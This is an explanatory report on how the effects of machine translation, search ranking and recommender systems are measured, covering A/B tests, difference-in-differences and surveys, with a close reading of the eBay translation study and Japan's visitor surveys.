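# What machine translation, search ranking, recommendation and face detection have changed: the evidence

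## How the effect of a machine-learning system can be measured

In machine learning, engineers collect examples of a task instead of writing out its rules, and a program adjusts its internal numbers until its output fits the examples. A narrow machine-learning system has learned one task in this way, such as translating a sentence or ordering a list of web pages. It differs from a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which takes on almost any request a person can put into words. Billions of people used narrow systems for years before general assistants arrived.

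Four families of machine-learning systems matter most in daily life. Machine translation turns text or speech in one language into another. Search ranking sets the order of a search engine's results. A recommender system selects which films, goods or posts to show each user, usually based on past behaviour. Face analysis covers several tasks that are easy to confuse. Face detection determines whether and where a face appears in an image. Face verification checks a face against one claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks. Face identification searches for a face in a list of many people, as police systems do.

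The effect of a machine-learning system is the difference between the outcome with the system and the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. The number of users doesn't measure this difference. If a billion people unlocked their phones with their faces and the face check vanished, they would type a code instead and lose a second or two each time. Few people are ever treated in a clinic with no interpreter, where a translation app is the only way for a doctor to learn what hurts, but for them the app may change a great deal. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person at the same moment, so every method of measurement needs a substitute for the missing one.

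### Three baselines

"Without the system" can mean with nothing in its place, with a simple rule instead, or with the previous algorithm. The baseline is the alternative used for comparison.

The measured effect of a system depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that out of every 10,000 visitors to an online bookshop, 400 buy something if the shop makes no suggestions, 500 if it shows everybody the same list of best-sellers, 540 if it uses the recommender it installed two years ago, and 550 if it uses this year's. The new recommender then raises the number of buyers by 37.5% over no suggestions, by 10% over the best-seller list and by 1.9% over its predecessor.

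Which figure to use depends on the question. A manager deciding whether the upgrade was worth the engineers' time needs the 1.9%. Someone who wants to know what machine learning has done for the shop needs the 10%, because a shop without machine learning would be unlikely to leave the space blank. The 37.5%, which is the figure most likely to appear in a press release, combines the value of learning from data with the value of suggesting anything at all.

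A company could report only minor improvements for years and still change its service a great deal. Ten successive gains of 2% compound to about 22%, assuming that every gain was real and lasted.

### A/B tests

The clearest evidence comes from A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives users either the old or a new version of a service and compares the two groups' averages. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the version. *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues, 2022) reports that the largest technology companies run hundreds of these tests on millions of users every day. Analysts often express the result as "lift", the difference as a percentage of the old-version group's average.

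Most measured effects are small. More than half of the ideas that companies test bring no meaningful improvement, according to Larsen and colleagues, and in some domains the failure rate is 90% or higher. Detecting small effects also requires large samples. As a rough rule, each group needs 16σ²/δ² users, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome (how much users differ from one another) and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. Larsen and colleagues imagine a shop whose visitors spend an average of $1.25 each in a week, with a standard deviation of $6. To detect a 5% change in revenue, the shop needs 147,456 users per group. A company with sales of $50 billion a year might care about a change of 0.02%, which is worth $10 million. With the same average and standard deviation, it would need 9.2 billion users per group, more than the world's population.

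The main weakness of A/B tests for judging what machine learning has changed is their baseline. A company usually tests a new version against the one it already runs, and has little reason to switch its recommender off for a million customers. So these tests mostly measure the bookshop's 1.9% rather than the 10%.

These tests are also short, typically about two weeks. In that time, people may click on a new feature because it is new, or dislike it before getting used to it. Running a test for longer helps only partly, because companies often recognise users by browser cookies, and a long test can lose 75% of its users as the cookies disappear. Users may also leave because of the change being tested. When researchers at Microsoft's search engine Bing tested heavier advertising, many users in the heavy group soon left, which biased any later comparison towards people who tolerated the adverts.

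The arithmetic also assumes that one user's outcome does not depend on which version another user got, but on a social network it can. If a new messaging tool prompts people to write more, their friends on the old tool will write back more, and the old tool will look better than it is.

A test comparing two recommendation algorithms can be biased if both keep learning while it runs, because they commonly learn from the same pool of clicks. If one shows people unfamiliar videos, the other can learn which of those videos people like without having to try them itself. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls this "symbiosis bias". Brennan and colleagues looked for signs of it in a live test that assigned whole countries to either an old algorithm or a new one that promoted recently published items. Among the countries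 that kept the old algorithm, those whose content had overlapped more with the treated countries' showed more engagement with the promoted items. We would expect this pattern if the old algorithm was learning from the new one's data, which would make the two algorithms look more alike than they are.

Giving each algorithm only the data from its own users stops data from leaking between the algorithms, but leaves each with less to learn from. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) points out that this loss is worst when only a small fraction of users gets the new version.

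### Natural experiments and before-and-after figures

Outsiders can rarely run randomised experiments on someone else's platform, but they can look for a natural experiment, which is a change that reached some people or places and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. In *Does machine translation affect international trade?*, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu used one such change, the introduction of a new translation system on eBay.

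The usual tool is difference-in-differences, the change in the affected group minus the change in the unaffected group over the same period. Suppose a marketplace starts translating its Portuguese listings automatically and leaves its Polish ones for next year. Weekly sales abroad go like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese listings (translated) | 200 | 260 | +60 |
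| Polish listings (not translated) | 150 | 180 | +30 |

The estimate is 60 − 30 = 30 extra sales a week. Judging by the Polish listings, Portuguese sales would have risen from 200 to 230 without translation. They actually rose to 260, which is 13% more than 230.

The comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had switched translation on. The groups can start at different levels, but the assumption could fail if a company first translated the language in which it expected the fastest growth, as it might well do. Researchers therefore check whether the groups moved together beforehand. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) warn in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that this check often has little power to detect a real difference in trends, and that going ahead only when the data pass it can itself bias the results.

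The estimate also depends on whether Polish and Portuguese sales would have risen by the same number or by the same percentage without translation. Polish sales rose by 30, or 20%. If Portuguese sales had also risen by 20% without translation, they would have reached 240, and the effect of translation would be only 20 sales, or 8%. The four numbers in the table aren't enough to determine which assumption is right.

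When a change reaches different places at different dates, the standard regression partly compares places that have just changed with places that changed earlier. In principle, it can then show harm even if every effect was beneficial. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, compared 1,430 such estimates from 116 economics papers with results from newer methods that avoid the problem. The sign flipped in 12% to 15% of comparisons, often within the range of noise, and Hull puts the chance of a statistically significant estimate with the wrong sign at 0.7% to 2.4%. An older study is therefore not suspect merely because it used the standard regression. Hull's comparison does not address whether trends were parallel in the first place.

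Before-and-after statistics leave out the unaffected group. In the marketplace example, they would attribute all 60 extra sales to translation. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025) state in *Difference-in-Differences Designs* that this works only if the outcome would have stayed exactly the same without the change. That assumption may be reasonable over a week, but it is very hard to believe over ten years of a police force's crime figures or an occupation's pay. People use such statistics anyway because a technology that reaches a whole country at once leaves no unaffected group to compare.

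### Structural models

Some counterfactuals have never existed anywhere, so no experiment can supply them. Researchers can instead simulate them with a structural model, which is a mathematical model of people's choices fitted to data. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) uses one to explain why most people use Google. In the model, a person's choice of search engine depends on beliefs about quality, the effort of switching, and whether the person is paying attention. To estimate these influences, the researchers ran a field experiment with desktop users in the United States. They required some Google users to make an active choice between search engines, paid others to try Bing, and changed the default to Bing for a third group.

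Once the model has been fitted to the data, researchers can set the effort of switching and inattention to zero in its equations and calculate which search engine people would use. In the revised version of their paper, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) simulate a market without these frictions and find that Bing's share doubles. This result depends partly on the experiment and partly on the model's equations. If people stay with Google for a reason the model omits, the fitting procedure will attribute that reason's effect to one of the included reasons, and the simulation can be wrong without any sign of the error in the data. This problem matters more the further the simulated market is from anything people have experienced.

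### Asking people what they would accept

Researchers can also ask users directly about their willingness to accept, which is the smallest payment for which a person would give a service up. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) gave each participant a single choice between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a stated sum. They varied the sum from $1 to $1,000 across participants, and the median valuation is the sum at which half would take the money. To discourage bluffing, they carried out the choice of one respondent in every 200, and paid only after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook.

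They wanted to measure consumer surplus, the value that users get from a service beyond what they pay for it. Someone who would have paid $100 for a pair of shoes but got them for $70 has a surplus of $30. When a service is free, nearly all of its value to users is surplus.

The answers are rough. The median for Facebook in 2016 was about $48 a month, with a 95% confidence interval from $32 to $72. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked about whole categories, such as all search engines or all online maps for a year, the choice was purely hypothetical, so respondents lost nothing by exaggerating. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and the gap can be very wide for free digital services. Respondents also consider only a service's value to themselves, so someone who passes on false news does not subtract the harm to those who read it.

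The baseline is a problem here too, because a person who loses every search engine loses the stored copy of the web, the search box and the learned ranking at once. Nobody can tell from the valuation how much of the value comes from the learned ranking.

### Clicks, alerts and what people care about

Every method needs an outcome to measure, but the outcomes that computers log automatically are rarely the ones that matter. The obvious example is engagement, which is how much people use a service, measured in clicks, views or time. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare it to eating potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may love chips, or may hope the host will take them away.

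Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having an impulsive side and a reflective side. With probability p an item appeals to the impulsive side, and the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to continue, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. A session can get longer because q went up, which leaves the user better off, or because p went up, which may leave the user worse off. The company sees only the length of the session. An A/B test on ten million people measures that length very precisely, but the company cannot tell from the test alone whether p or q went up. Kleinberg and colleagues think that even a small amount of other data about users could help.

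*Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) also models the people who make the content. If all users are alike, creators in the model respond to engagement-based ranking by adding attention-getting tricks until users get no net benefit. When the content would otherwise have had some value, users would do better with items picked at random. With two types of user, either engagement-based ranking or random selection can be better. These are theorems about hypothetical users, so they show that engagement-based ranking can be worse for users than random selection, but not how often it is. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence from real users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that its algorithm picked for them, although experiments at Twitter had shown that the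 algorithm kept people on the site for longer.

The effect of face identification is similarly hard to measure. A police force can count the alerts its cameras raise and the arrests that follow, but these counts don't measure whether the street is safer. That depends on crimes that did not happen and on whether officers stopped innocent people.

Companies own most of the click records, run nearly all of the A/B tests, and choose what to publish. If a company tests 100 useless changes at the usual 5% threshold, about five will look significant by chance, and two or three of those will look like gains. If it publishes only the gains, readers can't know about the other tests, even if every published figure is accurate. Academic work often depends on access to the same data and tests. For example, six of the nine people who wrote the paper on symbiosis bias worked at Google.

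Outside researchers can study a ranking algorithm without the company's records of user behaviour. Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users to install a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them, and compared these with the ten latest tweets from accounts the users followed. However, the volunteers came from one online work platform, and researchers cannot learn from ten tweets how a feed affects a person over a year.

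### When an effect counts as large

From here on, a large effect means a change of roughly 10 per cent or more in an outcome people care about, compared with the best available alternative and across many users. The alternative to a new version of a system is normally the old version, and the alternative to machine learning itself is the best that people could do without it. An incremental effect is an improvement of a few per cent over the previous method. By these definitions, the bookshop's upgrade was incremental, while the effect of learned recommendations as a whole only just counts as large, and only if the outcome of interest is the number of buyers.

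The one-tenth line is a convention, and an effect of 10% is not different in kind from one of 9%. The estimate in the marketplace example was either 13% or 8%, depending on an assumption that could not be tested with the data. An "incremental" effect can also be valuable, as it was for the company with $10 million at stake in a difference of 0.02%.

Percentage changes in different outcomes should not be compared directly. A 20% rise in clicks on a row of films may well matter less than a 2% fall in wrongful arrests. The same change can also be expressed as two very different percentages. If a phone used to reject its owner's face twice in 1,000 attempts and now does so once, its errors have fallen by 50%, and its success rate has risen from 99.8% to 99.9%.

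## Automatic translation on eBay and sales across borders

In 2014 eBay replaced the software that translated its listings for buyers in Latin America, and exports to those buyers rose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the change as a natural experiment, and their study is still the main causal evidence on machine translation and trade. Interpreting its results requires knowing what kind of software eBay installed and what buyers had before.

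### From phrase tables to language models

A phrase-based statistical system, the standard kind in 2014, starts from a large collection of human translations, such as the proceedings of the European Parliament. The program counts how often short phrases in one language correspond to phrases in the other, and stores the pairs in a table with their probabilities. A separate language model, trained only on English text, estimates which sequences of words are common in English. To translate a Spanish query, the program splits it into phrases, tries different English phrases from the table in different orders, and keeps the translation with the best combined score from the table and the language model.

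eBay's new system worked this way. Two of the company's staff, Guha and Heger (2014), in *Machine Translation for Global E-Commerce on eBay*, describe a standard phrase-based system running on the open-source program Moses. eBay trained it on public collections of translated text and on a smaller set of its own queries, titles and descriptions, which it paid human translators to work through. The system also had a list of brand names to leave alone, because "rei" is Portuguese for "king" and REI is a brand. A correct translation isn't always a useful one in a shop. "Bags of genuine leather" and "genuine leather bags" are both fair translations of the same Russian query, but the first wording brought up 160 items on eBay and the other 47,000.

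The big public translators began moving to neural networks in 2016. A neural system turns the whole source sentence into numbers and writes the translation piece by piece, so each choice can depend on the entire source and on everything written so far. Phrase tables work poorly when words that belong together are far apart. Large language models, the technology behind general assistants, learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, and can then do many tasks, including translation. They also follow instructions, so a shop can use one to work out what a buyer wants as well as to translate the words. By 2025 two general models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, led the preliminary results of the field's annual contest, according to Slator's trade news page *AI translation*.

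### What buyers had before

Spanish-speaking Latin America had no local eBay sites. Buyers there used the American site, with menus and category names already in Spanish. The new system began translating their search queries into English in May 2014 and listing titles into Spanish in July.

Microsoft's Bing Translator had been doing both jobs until then. To compare the two systems, eBay took its 500 most frequent queries and asked three linguists to accept or reject each translation. A majority of the linguists accepted 84.4% of Bing's translations and 91.4% of the new system's. Bing translated "ropa femenina" as "clothes female", for example, while the new system translated it as "women's clothing". The share of rejected translations fell by 45%, from 15.6% to 8.6%, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the change a moderate upgrade.

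The baseline is an older machine translator, so we can't learn from the study what eBay would have sold without any translation. This is easy to miss because MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch* mentions Bing but also quotes Brynjolfsson on the contrast between "when you had machine translation and when you didn't".

The switch to the in-house system may also have changed more than the wording of titles. Guha and Heger credit the system with faster responses and a 45% fall in unsuccessful searches. They also describe translated item descriptions and an option to translate messages between buyers and sellers. If any of these changes reached Latin America along with the new titles, the measured effect includes their effects too.

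### The estimate and its comparison groups

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had eBay's own records of what American sellers exported to each country. They compared the Spanish-speaking Latin American countries with all the other countries those sellers shipped to, using this regression:

log(exports) = β × (treated country × after May 2014) + exchange rate + country effect + month effect + error

The country effect absorbs lasting differences, such as Canada buying more than Peru. The month effect absorbs anything that moves all countries together, such as Christmas. That leaves β as the difference-in-differences estimate. For the number of items sold, with six months of data on each side of the rollout, β was 0.175, which the researchers report as 17.5%. (Strictly, 0.175 in natural logarithms is a rise of 19%, but reading it off directly is common practice.)

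They repeated the exercise with other comparison groups and with eBay's later rollout in Europe and earlier one in Russia. The estimates, read in the same way, were:

| Exports on eBay | Compared with | Outcome | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US to Spanish-speaking Latin America | US exports on eBay to other countries | Items | 17.5% | 20.9% |
| Same | Same | Dollars | 13.1% | 17.0% |
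| Same | Overall US exports to the same countries | Dollars | 11.8% | 13.3% |
| Same | US exports on eBay to Brazil | Items | 20.3% | 55.3% |
| UK and Ireland to France, Italy and Spain | Their exports on eBay to other countries | Items | 13.9% | 13.6% |
| Same | Their overall exports to the same countries | Dollars | 18.7% | 11.9% |
| English-speaking countries to Russia | Exports on eBay to Russia from elsewhere | Items | 17.1% | 12.0% |
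| Same | Their overall exports to Russia | Dollars | 5.8% | 0.9% |

The dollar value of sales rose less than the number of items sold because the average price fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that prices fell because American sellers faced stiffer competition. But sales also grew most for cheap goods, which would lower the average even if no seller cut a price.

The two comparisons test different alternative explanations. If eBay had become more popular everywhere in 2014, its exports to other countries would have risen too. If Latin Americans had started buying more American goods in general, overall US exports to them would have risen. Neither comparison would detect something that happened only on eBay and only in Latin America, such as an advertising campaign.

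Brazil is a poor comparison, even though it is a Latin American country that speaks another language. Guha and Heger list it among the markets their system was already serving in 2014, in Portuguese, which should have made the measured effect smaller. Instead the effect reached 55% over twelve months (74% if the logarithm is converted properly). Better titles can't plausibly explain an effect that large, so something else must have set Brazil apart.

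The Russian result is even weaker. eBay introduced the system there in January 2014, and soon afterwards Russia annexed Crimea and sanctions followed. The gain relative to overall exports is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they remain sceptical that they can measure the total effect in Russia. The European result is more robust, since every comparison shows a gain of between 12% and 19%.

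In Latin America the gain also took time to appear. The monthly estimates are about 5% for each of the first four months, too small to distinguish from noise, and then about 15% or more, reaching 28% by the twelfth month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the delay to sellers, who took some months to offer more goods abroad. The first six monthly estimates average about 9%, roughly half of the 17.5% reported for the same six months, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

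### Why 17.5% became 10.9%

The 2018 working paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues gives the headline gain as 17.5%, while the abstract of their 2019 article gives 10.9%. The figure changed because they used a different comparison for their main estimate, not because they found an error. The 17.5% comes from a comparison between countries and still appears in the article's online appendix. The article's main estimate comes from comparing listings with long titles to listings with short ones.

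If longer titles are harder for buyers who read little English, better translation should increase sales of long-titled goods more than sales of short-titled ones. An advertising campaign should increase both equally. Within the treated countries, exports rose by 1.06% for each additional word in the title, so a listing with fifteen words would have gained about ten percentage points more than one with five. The overall figure of 10.9% presumably comes from multiplying 1.06% by a title length of 10.3 words.

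The multiplication assumes that a title with no words would have gained nothing. The working paper estimates a gain of 5.4% for such a hypothetical listing, with a standard error of 4.3 points, so the assumption may be right, but the estimate is too imprecise to confirm it.

The two headline figures also measure different changes. The 17.5% figure covers the six months from May 2014 and combines the effects of translated queries and translated titles. The comparison by title length measures only the switch to translated titles in July, mostly over the six weeks before and after it, when the new query translation was already running. The smaller figure therefore leaves out any gains to buyers from better searches and most of the slow response by sellers.

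The comparison with distance changed for similar reasons. Earlier research on eBay had estimated that a 10% cut in the distance between two countries raises the value of their trade on the site by 3.51%. The working paper divides its 13.1% gain in dollars by that rate to get an equivalent cut in distance of 37.3%. In the published version the figure is 26.1%, as Washington University in St. Louis reports in *Machine learning reduces language barriers in global trade, research shows*. At the same rate, 26.1% implies a gain of about 9.2% in dollars, which fits the appendix's estimate of 0.89% per word. The equivalent cut in distance looks big partly because distance affects trade on eBay so little. By the one-tenth convention, the published effect is large when measured in items but falls just short in dollars.

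### What else could explain the gain

Advertising could also explain the gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant rise in buyer registrations in Latin America relative to other countries, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a rise of more than a quarter. Differences between products and between buyers are better evidence against advertising. The gain was about six percentage points smaller for standard products such as phones and books, which a buyer can identify from a model name, than for clothing, antiques and other goods that need describing. It was also about six points smaller for experienced buyers, who may know more English or already use other translation tools. Advertising could have produced this pattern only if it had favoured wordy listings, unusual goods and new buyers at once.

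The other rollouts showed the same pattern by title length, with gains of 0.8% per word for France, Italy and Spain and 0.5% for Russia. The published margins of error are not very reliable, because one rollout covered only three buying countries and the other only one. Russian had the smallest gain per word even though it improved the most on BLEU, a score for how closely a translation's wording matches a human one, rising from 14.07 under Bing to 23.57. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that BLEU scores cannot be compared across language pairs, so this mismatch may mean nothing.

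Diverted sales are harder to rule out. If a buyer in Lima now orders a jacket from Ohio instead of from a local shop, eBay's exports rise, but Peruvians buy no more jackets than before. Comparing eBay's exports with overall US exports doesn't detect this, because eBay carried only about 1.4% of US exports in the kinds of goods it sells. Diversion can also affect the comparison by title length. When a buyer switches from a short-titled listing to a long-titled one, sales fall in the first group and rise in the second, so the gap between them overstates the total gain.

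eBay was close to an ideal place for machine translation to raise sales. Its search queries averaged four words, the goods came with pictures, and neither buyers nor sellers had to change how they worked. Brynjolfsson told MIT News much the same, and cautioned against generalising to other uses of AI, where firms must reorganise first. This evidence gives little reason to expect similar gains in contracts or machine tools, let alone across a whole economy. eBay also supplied the data, and at least one of the researchers disclosed a financial relationship that might bear on the work.

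### Later evidence

*The 2020s Political Economy of Machine Translation* (2020) compares the eBay result with older studies, which found that countries sharing a language trade more. From those studies, it estimates that trade would rise by roughly 16% if translation removed half of the remaining language barrier between two markets. However, countries that share a language often share a colonial history, which could also increase trade, and the paper cautions against relying too heavily on the precise numbers, including eBay's.

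*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at a large, unnamed cross-border retail platform. One was a randomised test in May and June 2024 with 1.85 million people who searched in Arabic, Japanese or Polish. Half got the platform's basic translation of their queries into English. For the other half, a language model translated each query and refined it to match what the shopper seemed to mean. Sales per person were 2.9% higher with the language model (95% confidence interval from just above zero to nearly 6%), and the share of people who bought anything was 1.2% higher.

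The 2.9% gain is in the same direction as eBay's but far smaller, and it counts as incremental by the convention used for eBay. Several differences could account for the gap. The experiment changed only the translation of queries, while eBay had also replaced the translation of titles. Each language's test lasted nine days, too short for sellers to respond by offering more goods, and eBay's own gain was only about 5% until the fifth month. The language model also reinterpreted queries as it translated them, so even the 2.9% isn't purely an effect of translation. Two of the researchers were consultants to the platform during the project, and a third worked there.

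The same platform tried live translation in customer service in October 2023. About 200,000 customers who did not speak English reached agents in the Philippines who worked in English, and only some of the agents had live translation. The company's analysts reported that satisfaction was 5.2% higher with it, but gave Fang and colleagues no measure of statistical significance. The gain was modest even though, unusually, the baseline was no translation from the company. Higher satisfaction does not necessarily mean higher sales, and some customers may have managed in English or pasted the messages into their own translator.

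Companies have published more about the scale of translation for reviews and bookings than about its effects. Slator reported that the home-rental company Airbnb began translating listings and reviews automatically in November 2021, in more than 60 languages. Airbnb's *Translation Engine launches Reviews after expanding to Messages this summer* gives a total of more than 550 million reviews on the site by June 2022, but that total doesn't measure how many guests booked a room they would otherwise have passed over. Guests could already translate reviews by clicking a button under each one, so comparing bookings before and after the change would mostly measure the effect of removing that click.

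## Translation apps for travellers, patients and asylum seekers

eBay could measure the effect of a new translation system because it recorded every sale. Nobody keeps a record like that when a tourist holds a phone over a menu in Osaka, so the best-known figures on translation apps count how much people use them. Yao (2026), in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*, reports that more than a billion people ask Google for translation help each month. They translate about a trillion words a month in Google Translate, in Google Search, and in Lens and Circle to Search, two tools that read text through a phone's camera or from its screen.

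That comes to about 1,000 words per person per month. The most commonly translated phrase in April 2026 was "thank you", and about a third of people who use Translate on a phone do so to learn or practise a language. Google's user totals don't separate someone who looks up "thank you" before a holiday from a patient with no interpreter.

### Japan's airport surveys

Japan is a good place to look for an effect, because many visitors cannot read or speak the language and the government has asked them about it for years. The Japan Tourism Agency interviews departing foreign visitors at airports about what gave them trouble during their stay. Visitors can choose any number of items from a list, which includes communicating with staff in places such as shops, restaurants and stations. The latest round, *Survey on the Reception Environment for Foreign Visitors to Japan* (2026), covered 4,110 people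 interviewed between November 2025 and January 2026. These dates fall in fiscal 2025 because the Japanese fiscal year starts in April.

Earlier figures come from the agency's survey on multilingual support for fiscal 2017, which also gives the 2016 result, and from its reports for fiscal 2018, 2019, 2023 and 2024. The agency ran no survey from 2020 to 2022. The last column below is the share with staff trouble divided by the share with any trouble.

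| Fiscal year | Visitors interviewed | Trouble communicating with staff | No trouble of any kind | Staff trouble among those with any trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5,332 | 32.9% | 30.1% | 47% |
| 2017 | 3,225 | 26.1% | 34.8% | 40% |
| 2018 | 4,037 | 20.6% | 36.6% | 32% |
| 2019 | 4,006 | 17.0% | 38.6% | 28% |
| 2023 | 4,012 | 22.5% | 29.7% | 32% |
| 2024 | 4,189 | 15.2% | 51.1% | 31% |
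| 2025 | 4,110 | 15.4% | 43.7% | 27% |

Reported trouble with staff halved in nine years among visitors to Japan, but this is weak evidence that translation apps helped. Nearly all of the fall had happened by 2019, and other complaints fell even faster. From 2016 to 2019, trouble with staff fell by 48%, trouble with free Wi-Fi by 62%, and trouble with changing money, which translation apps don't address, by 83%. Either travel was getting easier in many ways at once, or visitors had become less inclined to complain.

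The drop from 22.5% to 15.2% between 2023 and 2024 looks similar. The share of visitors with no trouble rose by 21 percentage points over the same period, and among those who did have trouble, the share who named staff barely moved. The last column did fall a long way between 2016 and 2019, which is more favourable to the apps. But part of that fall could be because the agency added a shortage of rubbish bins to the list in 2019. The bins immediately became the most common complaint, and anyone who complained only about them would previously have counted as having no trouble.

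The agency also changed the wording of the item on staff. Up to 2019, the item referred to being unable to communicate with staff. From 2023, it referred to communication with staff and gave "English not understood" as an example. A visitor who managed to buy the right train ticket, but with difficulty, might choose the newer item but not the older one, so the new wording may explain some of the rise between 2019 and 2023.

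The sample changed too. Interviewers worked at six airports in 2017, four in 2018 and five from 2019, and the months of the interviews also varied. Chinese visitors made up 19.7% of the sample in 2017 and 12.2% in 2025. Over the same period, the share of first-time visitors to Japan fell from 42.6% to 30.3%. The agency found in 2018 that people who had visited more often had less trouble with staff.

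The shift towards repeat visitors probably explains some of the change but not most of it. As a rough estimate, suppose that in 2017 first-time visitors were twice as likely as repeat visitors to have trouble with staff. The shift alone would then have lowered the overall figure from 26.1% to 23.9%, about a fifth of the actual fall to 15.4%. Better signs and better-prepared staff may explain more. By March 2020 the agency was running studies and subsidy programmes to improve multilingual signs and services. Some of the subsidies were for digital tools, so the effect of the official effort is hard to separate from that of the technology.

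### What visitors did about it

In 2017, 44.7% of visitors said they had solved a language problem with a translation app on their own phone or tablet, and 42.6% said they had solved one with gestures. In 2025, 68% of those who had trouble communicating with staff said that they or the staff had used a translation tool. The two app figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2017 survey asked what had solved problems with staff or signs, while the 2025 survey asked only what people had done when they had trouble with staff. The groups also differ. The agency's 2017 report gives all 3,225 interviewees as the base for its figure, although at most 48% of them had reported trouble with staff or signs. The 2025 figure covers only the 634 people who had trouble with staff.

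More comparable figures show no growth in use, although translation software improved over the two years they cover. In the agency's small follow-up at Tokyo's Haneda airport in April 2024, 76% of the 114 people who had trouble with staff had used a translation tool. The share was above 70% in the fiscal 2024 survey and 68% a year later.

Tools didn't always work, either. In 2025, 31% of visitors who had trouble communicating with staff gave up at some point, or about 5% of all visitors interviewed. People could choose more than one answer, so some who gave up may have tried an app first. At Haneda, 34% of tool users said the staff's side of the exchange had not gone smoothly, most often because the staff were not used to the tool.

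All these percentages leave out the people for whom an app worked best. The agency asks about tools only when a visitor has had trouble, so it never asks someone who pointed a phone at a menu, read it and ordered lunch without difficulty. If apps became nearly perfect, the agency would ask about them only in the few cases where they had failed or nobody had thought to use one.

Another of the agency's questions covers some of these missing people. In 2025, 91% of visitors said that communicating with staff had been convenient in at least one city, and the agency asked them why. Two-thirds of them said that staff spoke English or the visitor's own language. About half (46% of everyone interviewed) said they had been able to use a communication aid, a category that includes printed sheets of phrases to point at as well as translation devices and tablets.

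When the agency asked visitors in 2017 which communication tool hotels most needed, 909 of the 1,690 who answered chose the printed sheet, 527 chose translation on a tablet and 254 chose interpretation by telephone. The answers for shops were similar. Opinions may well have changed, but for checking in or making a small purchase, the best alternative to machine translation is a printed sheet that costs almost nothing. In 2025, the most common places for trouble with staff were restaurants (38%) and stations (27%), where a mistake usually means a disliked dish or a missed train.

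### Translation and the choice of destination

Translation could also affect whether people travel at all. *Digital Platforms and the Demand for International Tourism Services*, a World Bank working paper (Lopez-Cordova, 2020), provides indirect evidence. It uses a gravity model, which predicts the number of visitors between two countries from their populations, incomes, distance apart and links such as a common language. In data for 2004 to 2017, the coefficient on a common language is 0.688. Since the model is in logarithms, two countries with a common language exchange e^0.688, or about twice, as many visitors as an otherwise similar pair without one.

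This advantage shrank, and by 2017 the multiplier was about 16% smaller than in 2004. It was also smaller for travellers from countries where people used online travel services heavily. Lopez-Cordova measured use by how often people in each country searched Google for five travel sites, including TripAdvisor and Booking.com. A common language multiplied visits by about 2.1 for travellers from low-use countries and by about 1.8 for those from high-use countries.

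Lopez-Cordova suggests that travel sites lower the language barrier because they operate in several languages. That is plausible, but he measures only internet use and searches, not translation. The advantage of a past colonial relationship shrank by about a third over the same years, twice as much as the advantage of a common language, and translation software can't easily explain that. The language advantage was already clearly smaller by 2010, six years before Google moved its translator to neural networks. Something broader, such as cheaper flights or more people learning English, could have weakened both ties. The arrivals also include business travellers, who go abroad for different reasons.

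Neither the Japanese surveys nor the gravity model isolates the effect of translation on travel. The closest causal estimate, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, is for goods sold on eBay. Airbnb could probably produce one for travel with an A/B test of translated listings. It has instead announced that its translation engine improved the quality of more than 99% of its listings. That figure, which Slator reports came from an evaluation Airbnb commissioned, measures the quality of the translations rather than their effect on travel.

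### Live speech

Google now offers spoken translation through any pair of headphones, using models that translate speech directly into speech. Over a third of these sessions last longer than five minutes, which Yao takes as a sign that people are having longer and more meaningful conversations. Some surely are, but session length measures only engagement. A ten-minute session could be a job interview, a tour guide's talk that the listener only half follows, or two people repeating themselves.

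*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people worked or chatted through a machine translator. Participants learned to repeat themselves and vary their words less, and when a sentence made no sense they relied on the gist of the conversation. This often worked, but they spoke less naturally. They also had trouble telling whether a confusing remark came from the other person or the software, and could misjudge what their partner meant or had contributed. Most of these studies predate current speech models, which may make fewer errors, but the remaining errors would not necessarily be easier to notice.

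### When a mistranslation is costly

A translation error can be more dangerous for a patient than for a traveller, partly because the stakes are higher and partly because the mistake may not be discovered in time. A diner who orders chicken and gets liver finds out within minutes, but a patient sent home with the wrong dose written in fluent Portuguese may not find out until it has done harm.

Machine translation is already common in British public services. Nunes Vieira surveyed 2,520 people who work in them and found that 33% had used it in their jobs, according to Carpuat and colleagues. Most of the use was in health and social care, with some in legal, emergency and police services. Few had formal training in it, and many relied on their own devices and on public tools such as Google Translate and ChatGPT. The survey shows that staff use these tools where errors could matter, but not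 how often the translations were wrong or what happened to the people staff were serving.

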